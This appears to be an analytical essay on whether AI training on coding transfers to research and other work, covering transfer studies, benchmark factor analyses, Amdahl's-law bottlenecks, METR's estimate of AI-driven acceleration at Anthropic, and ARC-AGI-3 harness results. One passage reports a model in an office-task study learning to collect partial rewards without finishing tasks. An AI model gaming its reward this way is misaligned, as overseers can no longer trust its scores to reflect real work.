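*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported an encouraging early result. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics in two ways. The version trained with reinforcement learning also improved on other reasoning tasks and on nearly all the tests that needed little reasoning. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, stagnated or declined on the tests that needed little reasoning. On a coding test, the reinforcement-learning version scored 17.1 points higher than the fine-tuned one.

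Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen and a second model, Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems from the same collection. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse, so the 2025 result depended partly on the model used. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance on every other test.

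To see why, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their mathematical account, training makes a model choose only among the strategies it favoured, in the same proportions as before. If F is the set of favoured strategies and V the set that works on a new task, the chance of picking one that works becomes:

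P(F and V) / P(F)

The same training can help a model with one new task and hurt it on another. Suppose a model uses approach A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and training favours A and B until C disappears. Its chance of choosing the right approach rises from 50% to 62.5% on a task where only A works, but falls from 20% to zero where only C works. This is an idealised limit, and in practice 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in the 16 earlier samples for the same question, though those approaches may have been new or just rare.

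Studies that train models on code have also found mixed effects. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on code helped a model that had already been trained to follow instructions do better on most other tests. A base model without that earlier training did worse on some of them, partly because it picked up rigid formatting that made its answers hard to extract. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a model's score on a mathematics competition fell by 0.20 points and its instruction-following score by 0.48 after a stage of coding-agent training on about 4,000 tasks, so the training had little effect on either.

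Transfer can fail even within programming. According to *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), agents trained to fix reported issues don't reliably get better at writing tests or building libraries. But training a Qwen model on tasks that required it to explore a code base and reason about it improved its results on benchmarks for all three kinds of work, even though the training included none of them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents' skills transfer better when the training environments show them a lot of information and demand more planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent sees also helped. The design of training tasks may matter as much as their subject.

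The most favourable evidence comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, who trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke any code that had worked before. An agent that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25, while one that met all 12 but failed one of 100 existing tests scored zero.

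| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features in existing software) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (harder command-line work) | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The researchers also read pairs of runs on the same task. On a numerical problem with no reference answer, the original model wrote a program based on the wrong assumption that one dimension was enough, then tested it against data built on the same assumption. The trained model picked a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used that input and solution to check its program independently. The check exposed a fault before the model submitted its work. The training set had no problems of this type, so the model seems to have learned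 a habit of checking.

That habit would have helped the agent that blamed the learning rate. However, every benchmark in the study involves coding or command-line work. The researchers mainly read runs on tasks that the model solved only after training, where its habits would look best. They work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks. The large gain on SWE-Marathon was an increase from one solved task to five, out of only 20.

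In an earlier Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the other direction. They trained a different model on 363 office tasks, such as those involving spreadsheets and calendars, with no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of its coding runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112.

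This supports the premise that office work and programming share skills, though it doesn't show that coding practice improves office work. With 731 test problems, a gain of 5.8 points is about 2.6 standard errors, so the choice of test problems probably doesn't explain it. But there was only one training run. The model also began by imitating successful runs from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and may have learned its working habits from those.

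### Why benchmark scores rise together

People often cite the simpler evidence that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. In Epoch AI's comparison of 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean they ranked the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

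Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common factor behind these scores. In simplified form, it treats the score of model m on benchmark b as:

score = a_b + w_b × g_m + remainder

Here a_b reflects how easy the benchmark is, w_b how strongly it depends on the common factor, and g_m how much of that factor the model has. The factor accounted for about half the variation in the data. The calculation doesn't show what g is, so it may not be a general ability that coding practice could raise.

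Suppose a company runs separate training programmes in code, law and chemistry, and each adds ten points a year to its own subject and nothing to the others. Across three years of models, the best at code will also be the best at law and chemistry, and a single factor, g, will explain all the variation in scores. Here g measures the company's total effort. If the company cancelled the law programme, law scores would stop rising however much code the models practised.

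Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one ability drives every skill, from a "contingent" world, where developers have to improve each skill separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Correlations between benchmarks are also higher when the scores cover models released over many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

After the common factor, the next-largest pattern in the scores distinguishes models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five models that fit it best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar effort in advanced mathematics, its models didn't stand out there. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It considers developers' spending on specialised training environments stronger evidence, though companies might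 pay for these even if skills transferred well.

### How agents do outside software

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025), one of the first comparisons across fields, extended METR's method from software to other benchmarks. Horizons for science questions and mathematics contests were roughly similar to those for software, but in a preliminary version, horizons for operating a desktop computer were about 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, a hundredfold gap takes just over two years to close.

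METR found similar growth across fields, which could come from transfer between them or from training in all of them at once. The comparison is also old. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that computer use has caught up considerably, although that test uses different tasks from the 2025 test.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, is a better test of current agents. Professionals in 55 fields submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The researchers turned these into 1,490 tasks and released about a tenth of them. In each run, an agent works for up to five hours on a virtual computer with the relevant software, and a program usually compares its output with the expert's.

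The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported 26.2% in July. In the easiest group of tasks, the agent fully completed 38.1% but had an average score of 64.7%, so it got many of the rest partly right. It completed none of the tasks in the hardest group.

The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but 23.3% on the part of the Berkeley exam that needs no graphical programs. Its Terminal-Bench skills didn't guarantee success at professional work done from the command line. But the Berkeley tasks are longer and harder, so poor transfer may not explain the whole gap.

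Sun and colleagues sorted the failed runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attributed this mainly to missing knowledge of the field. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents often wrote scripts instead of using it. Coding skill may even have encouraged this, since an agent that is good at writing scripts has a reason to treat every task as a scripting problem.

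Scores also differed by field. Computational mathematics and agriculture were near the top, while education stayed below 25%. Sun and colleagues suspect that models get far more training in fields close to programming. The DELEGATE-52 results fit that explanation, since they were much better in Python than in most other fields.

The scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.6% of the tasks in July, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). A later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%, on a slightly smaller set of tasks. But the rise doesn't show whether gains in coding carry over to other work. OpenAI featured the exam when it released GPT-5.6, which gives developers a reason to train directly on professional work, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gain came from such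 training.

### Rewriting research as checkable code

A company may not need transfer if it can turn research itself into the kind of task that made agents good at programming. The argument is:

1. An agent can do most research work by writing and running code.
2. A program can judge whether the result is good.
3. The program's verdict stays accurate when agents train hard to score well.
4. So agents can learn research in the same way they learned coding.

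Sun and colleagues argue that, across professional work, progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with verifiable answers.

A lot of research involves skills besides coding, such as looking at images or using specialised programs. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a researcher describes asking models to reproduce his old paper on evolving 3D shapes to match words such as "elephant", which originally took only about 500 lines of code. Models have improved a lot at the task, but they still have trouble debugging their code and judging whether the shapes look right. He expects these problems to disappear within the year. He is less sure that models will come up with simple, neat ideas of their own.

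Some results are hard for a program to judge unless the task is changed. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task for their exam because there is no objective test of whether the game is good. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. That comparison is possible because someone else has already made the design decisions. Similarly, reproducing a known research result is easy to grade, but it doesn't test whether an agent can decide which results are worth looking for.

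Pachocki thinks training can go further. He says OpenAI has seen encouraging signs that reinforcement learning scales to more general tasks, though he gives no figures. His approach is to teach models to evaluate partial progress, which would help with long tasks and with tasks that are hard to grade. He says ordinary training on text already gives models some idea of what good unfinished work looks like. The approach could work well where experts broadly agree on quality, but they often disagree about research proposals.

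Training can also weaken the link between a score and good work. In the office study, Mehta and colleagues at first rewarded the model for parts of a run. The model learned to earn those rewards instead of finishing the task, so they switched to one reward for the whole run. Hidden tests and better scoring rules can fix faults like this once somebody notices them, but noticing them may take much longer in research.

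### Coding agents that build training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a program that grades the results. They are themselves software, which suggests another way for coding to help:

1. Coding agents can build environments for skills other than coding.
2. Those environments teach the skills they are meant to teach.
3. Enough of them will cover the work that research requires.
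4. So better coding agents lead to better agents for everything else.

Epoch AI comes close to this position, though it doesn't say that agents will build the training environments. It describes developers investing heavily in environments for particular industries, and doubts that anything in principle prevents them from training on everything. It also warns that in the contingent world, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." If agents built environments cheaply, each improvement would cost less, and models could improve broadly even if training in one skill never improved another.

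For now, agents aren't very good at building environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 29% of tasks that involved such environments. But agents could still lower the cost of building them, because a person can review the environments and fix or discard the bad ones.

The more serious difficulty is that whoever writes a grader has to know what good work looks like. An agent with poor research taste can write a grader for taste, but the grader will probably have the same flaws. For some skills, though not for choosing a line of research, the agent can avoid this problem by starting from the answer. An agent that plants faults in old training runs, for example, doesn't need to be good at diagnosis, because it already knows where the faults are.

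Covering every task in training would also be hard, because research keeps producing new ones. When the interviewer suggested to Pachocki that reinforcement learning still looks like tackling one thing at a time, he accepted that some of this work is necessary but didn't think it conflicted with scaling up simple, general methods. The two could be compatible if training on thousands of environments eventually teaches models to handle unfamiliar ones. The studies above suggest that variety and good design help, but none of them tested tasks as varied as those in a whole research career.

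### From automated coder to automated researcher

The last claim is about the speed of research and needs no transfer of skills:

1. Coding limits how many experiments researchers can run.
2. More experiments lead to better training methods.
3. Better methods give agents the skills they still lack, including research taste.
4. So faster coding brings forward the end of the other limits.

The AI Futures Project based its forecasts on this reasoning. Pachocki says something similar about OpenAI, that the quality of its current models increasingly helps determine how fast its research moves.

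The AI 2027 scenario distinguishes a superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher. The coder does all of an AI company's programming better and faster than the company's best engineers. The researcher also matches the best people at deciding what to investigate. To forecast the time between the two, the forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from the first to the second without AI help, then divided by how much AI would speed up research. They assumed a fivefold speed-up at the coder stage, rising to 25-fold at the researcher stage.

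If people alone would need four years to give an AI excellent research taste, a constant fivefold speed-up would cut that to almost ten months. If the speed-up instead grew from five to 25, by a fixed percentage with each step of progress, the work would take about five months, which is also the gap in the scenario. But the result depends on the estimates used. If people would need 20 years, the same calculation gives two years. If the speed-up rose only from twofold to tenfold, even the four-year task would take a year.

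The later AI Futures model, first published in December 2025, replaces this single estimate with a simulation. It starts from an automated coder that can take over all of a company's programming. Programming labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The results improve the company's next AI models, which then have better taste. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research effort, which weakens the feedback loop.

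In this model, taste improves along with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The forecasters estimate the rate from how quickly AI has improved on various other measures. Suppose agents start two standard deviations below the best researchers in taste. If each tenfold increase in effective compute raises their taste by one standard deviation, they need a hundredfold increase to catch up. At half that rate, they need a ten-thousandfold increase. A fairly small change in this rate, which nobody has measured directly, therefore makes a large difference to the forecast.

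The method makes most sense in Epoch AI's "deep" world, where research taste improves along with everything else. In the "contingent" world, past gains on other measures are weak evidence of gains in taste, and a company would have to collect training data for taste separately. That could be slow even with plenty of computing power, because experts need about an hour to produce one reliable comparison of two research proposals.

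It is also unclear what taste consists of. If it is mostly broad knowledge and good reasoning, it should keep improving with general ability, and the forecasters' assumption is reasonable. If it comes from years of seeing which experiments proved useful, agents need that experience or a good substitute for it.

Some criticisms imply faster progress. Researchers who no longer have to write code can run more experiments and see the results sooner, which might improve their research taste, and agents could learn from the same results. Ideas may not keep getting harder to find at the past rate once AI does much of the searching. A company short of computing power for experiments could also use some of the chips that serve its customers. Each of these would shorten the time agents take to progress from coding to research, but only if the extra experiments are informative enough to learn from.

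Pachocki expects agents to progress gradually from research intern to full researcher. He distinguishes the two by how long an agent can work alone and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern can test a particular idea for improving a model, while a full researcher could start from a request as vague as "Go improve model capability". On this view, a company could track progress by giving its agents vaguer instructions each year and checking whether their work was still useful.

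## How far one weak step holds back the whole research process

An agent that writes code ten times as fast doesn't make research ten times as fast, because somebody still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and decide what the results mean. Simple arithmetic shows how much these steps could limit the overall speedup, but people disagree about whether research fits that arithmetic.

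### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the standard argument in 1967, to explain why extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Suppose a fraction f of the original time goes on work that becomes s times faster, and the rest doesn't change. The whole job then speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a research project takes ten days and agents make 80% of the work ten times faster, eight of the days shrink to 0.8 and the other two remain. The project then takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take two days, so it could be at most five times faster.

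The unaided work now takes up 71% of the time, so improving it would help the most. Making the agents' part 20 times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.2. If agents instead took on half of the unaided work, at the original tenfold rate, the overall speed-up would rise to 5.3. For the whole project to go ten times faster, agents would have to help with at least 90% of the work, however fast they were.

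It is hard to predict which work will stay slow. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that human coders may soon stop writing code themselves, but that it may take longer before an AI can negotiate to acquire a collection of undigitised scientific papers. Designing new algorithms seemed fairly safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

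### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same work as before, in the same proportions. But when one kind of work gets faster, people usually do more of it. John Gustafson raised this objection in 1988, pointing out that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours of a ten-hour day on work that agents now make ten times faster. If she still spends eight hours on it, she does in one day what used to take 82 hours. Measured by volume of work, her speed-up is 8.2, compared with 3.6 under Amdahl's law.

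Much of the extra work is probably worth less, since she had reasons for not doing it before. METR (2026) asked about value separately from speed in a survey on the use of AI tools, partly because people may take on tasks that AI handles quickly but that wouldn't otherwise be worth their time.

The law also leaves no room for substitution, where more of the fast work replaces some of the slow work. An hour of analysis by an agent might show that an experiment isn't worth running, for example. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research depends equally on labour L and computing power C, and both start at 1, a standard formula for its output is:

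output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows what happens when labour grows and computing power stays the same. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 0 or 1, so we use its limit, which is the smaller of the two inputs when σ is 0 and the square root of their product when σ is 1.

| Elasticity σ | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
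| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | no ceiling |

The row for σ = 0.5 gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law with f at 50%. At lower values of σ the slow input matters even more, and at 1 or above it no longer sets a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two models and got opposite answers. In one, labour and computing power were good substitutes, but in the other, which accounts for the growing scale of leading AI models, each was of little use without the other. Four companies over ten years provide few observations, and all of them come from before agents could do hours of work alone.

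Running attempts in parallel is another way to get around a slow step. In the training-run example, suppose each candidate fix has a 20% chance of working and each full test takes three days. Testing one fix at a time takes 15 days on average to find one that works. Testing ten at once gives an 89% chance of finding one within three days, but it uses the computing power of ten tests, compared with an average of five when testing one at a time. Parallel work therefore saves time only for a team with spare computing power.

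Some work can't run in parallel, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a lack of people and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of working in parallel. That could change if automation increases the supply of research labour very quickly. Software that coordinates teams of agents would help a single project use more of that labour.

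### Review as the slow step

Human review is a slow step that more agents can't speed up. Take an illustrative task that would occupy a person for four hours. An agent attempts it, the person spends half an hour reviewing the result, and she redoes the task herself if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability p, she saves on average:

4p − 0.5 hours

She saves about 1.3 hours on average if the agent succeeds 46% of the time, which was OpenAI's October success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, and 3.1 hours if it succeeds 90% of the time. Delegating wastes her time only if the agent succeeds less than one time in eight.

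These savings assume that the review catches every failure. If it misses one failure in five, and each missed failure takes ten hours to fix later, her saving at 46% drops by about half, to 0.7 hours, while her saving at 90% hardly changes. Better agents therefore help both by leaving fewer failures to redo and by leaving fewer for the review to miss.

Whether failed tasks must be redone matters just as much. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer could do two such tasks unaided. With an agent that succeeds 46% of the time, she finishes three if she has to redo every failure. If she can drop the failures, she can spend the whole day reviewing and finish more than seven. A team can usually drop one of twenty speculative ideas, but not a repair to the software that every experiment runs on.

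Software developers already seem to produce code faster than they can turn it into products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The extra code might be waiting for review, or each release might contain more of it. Either way, the downloads suggest users didn't gain much from it, though people also have limited time to try new software.

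METR's Kwa, giving his own view, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic. If the work that isn't coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the amount of code only up to a limit. For example, if a researcher spends half her time on coding and coding then stops taking any time, she has twice as much time for the rest and can use twice as much code. Any increase beyond that is either code she doesn't need or code that replaces some of her other work, and the amount of code alone doesn't show which.

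### When only the best result counts

Weak skills may matter less than Amdahl's law suggests if research rewards the best result and ignores the failures. In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that someone can be world-class by being very good at one part of the job. He knows a top researcher who probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview. A researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed if they produce an important piece of work every few years. Wei contrasts researchers with a soccer defender, who can lose a game with one mistake, and a pianist, who has to play every part of a concerto well.

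He is writing about people, but his argument could also apply to agents. Where failed runs use few resources, average success rates may understate what agents contribute to discovery, just as a count of failed projects would understate a good researcher's contribution.

But the researcher who can't code presumably has colleagues who can, so his weakness doesn't slow the project. A step that neither agents nor people do quickly, however, still holds everyone up. A team also has to recognise the best result, which takes experts a lot of time unless a program can test the ideas.

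In parts of AI research, too, one mistake can ruin the whole result. A single wrong setting can spoil a two-week training run, however good the idea behind it was. Wei's argument is strongest for generating ideas and weakest for the expensive work of turning an idea into a finished model.

### Computing power for experiments

Computing power is a separate constraint, since even an agent with perfect judgement would need chips to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

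labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If R&D compute (the chips that run experiments) stays fixed, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times faster, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. Progress has no absolute ceiling here because σ is 1, but each further gain takes a larger increase in labour.

Small experiments use fewer chips, but some improvements show up only in large experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. An agent that tested the design only on small models might discard it. Davidson thinks this slows research only slightly, because AI companies probably measure the progress of their algorithms every few months and their training runs have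 little time to grow between measurements. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether such constraints are holding research back comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on company data and about 15 interviews. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

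METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

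The estimate changes with the choice of models and methods. Anthropic earlier reported 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

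Even an accurate index wouldn't show how much faster research has become on messy problems. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other developers go faster.

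### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though most of the reasoning behind that figure is redacted. If progress is twice as fast as before and the causes add up, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted.

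The cause of faster progress matters for Anthropic's safety commitments because the company's policy sets a threshold at doubled progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

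If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. A model's overall capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Since growth in training compute didn't accelerate, the algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
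2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the amount without AI.

Cotra notes that the result fits what Anthropic's staff report. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to a company-wide speed-up.

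By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain requires AI to speed up nearly all of the work. A researcher who still spends one hour of an eight-hour day in meetings can't gain more than eightfold. On Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August. Even if that work had stopped taking any human time, the gain would have been only 1.35-fold. Nearly all of a tenfold gain would therefore have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead. This is possible, and METR was told that such help, rather than autonomous work, is the main source of the acceleration. But Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it isn't evidence that AI did.

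Some sceptics give computing power more of the credit. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes reactions from critics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, neither speaking for their employer. The critics objected that the evidence lacked rigour, partly because of the redactions, or that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from even faster growth in its spending on compute.

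Tadepalli's more specific version of the argument about compute is that if AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Once he allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and R&D compute grew at the same rate, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect under the exponents in Greenblatt's model, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

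This doesn't contradict METR's finding, which covers training compute and not the chips used for experiments. But Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's actual allocation isn't public. AI could also have contributed indirectly to the increase if Anthropic provided the extra chips because AI had given researchers more to test.

The same unknown affects what the study implies about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in compute, which rules out the view that a shortage of chips cancels any gain from more labour. If algorithms improved two to three times as fast, as Cotra estimates, the result would also be hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and compute, which caps the speed-up from labour at twofold when the two have equal weights.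 But if Anthropic sharply increased its R&D compute, the doubling is much weaker evidence of how much labour alone can speed up progress. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would be a significant obstacle in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR doesn't name human review or research taste among these limits, though either could slow algorithmic progress. According to McCandlish's summary of the study, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so Anthropic's pace still depends partly on how quickly its researchers can make them.

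## How soon the limits might be overcome

Forecasts of when AI will match the best researchers, or good professionals in general, range from 2027 to 2050. They differ partly because forecasters have different systems in mind. Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about whether today's limits will be overcome as quickly as earlier ones were, now that agents help build the next models.

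### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tested a limit that seemed large in March 2026 and had almost gone by September. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) describes the test as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test, the best model scored about 0.5%. With the foundation's standard harness, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

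The harness mattered almost as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had done so badly that OpenAI looked for a reason. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol did better when the harness kept its reasoning from earlier moves and turned on compaction. In one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's.

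Astra's score of 99.9% also came from a harness that kept its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness, so keeping earlier work helped far more than thinking for longer. On cases both harnesses solved, runs with the better one used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

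TNW admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the score rises from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, still a large gain for models released a few months apart.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says the harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the claim is true, a model from July already had most of the ability the test requires. But by then people knew what the games required, and some of that knowledge may have gone into the harness. Either way, once someone finds that the software is causing a limit, it can be removed without new training.

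### What the games leave out

Some of what Astra did looks like research. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This habit of forming a theory and testing it could have helped the agent that blamed the learning rate.

But a game responds to every move immediately, and it's clear when a level has been completed. In the training-run example, a proper test takes days and the score can rise by chance. ARC Prize calls its test a limited one in closed environments and says that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. In ShellBench, the same model failed more than a third of its runs on everyday errands, often because it overlooked something the user hadn't spelled out.

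The limits that make good benchmarks also tend to be overcome first, because if researchers can score a test automatically, companies can train on tasks like it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, the 50% time horizon will be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For the same tasks at 90% reliability, it expects a horizon of only hours or days.

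The record of past limits is good evidence of how soon agents will improve at work that a program can check, but much weaker evidence for other work. Even so, METR thinks models have also improved at designing evaluations, which no program can grade, going from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year.

### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

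He changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 a model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which took its model 88 hours.

Ord objects that these are proofs, and that "there is currently very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel answers that AI research needs fewer such questions, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change improves the model, while mathematicians want to understand concepts. Testing thousands of plausible changes would therefore be worth more in AI than in mathematics. He mentions researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

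That example benefits from hindsight. We now know which of the ideas available in 2015 to combine, but a researcher at the time had to pick them out from many that led nowhere. An agent can try more combinations than a person, but testing them takes more resources than in mathematics, where a failed proof wastes only the model's own computing time.

Another objection, from Cindy Wu, is that most of the work lies in turning a fuzzy goal into a measure that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that AI research already has such measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters a new video game.

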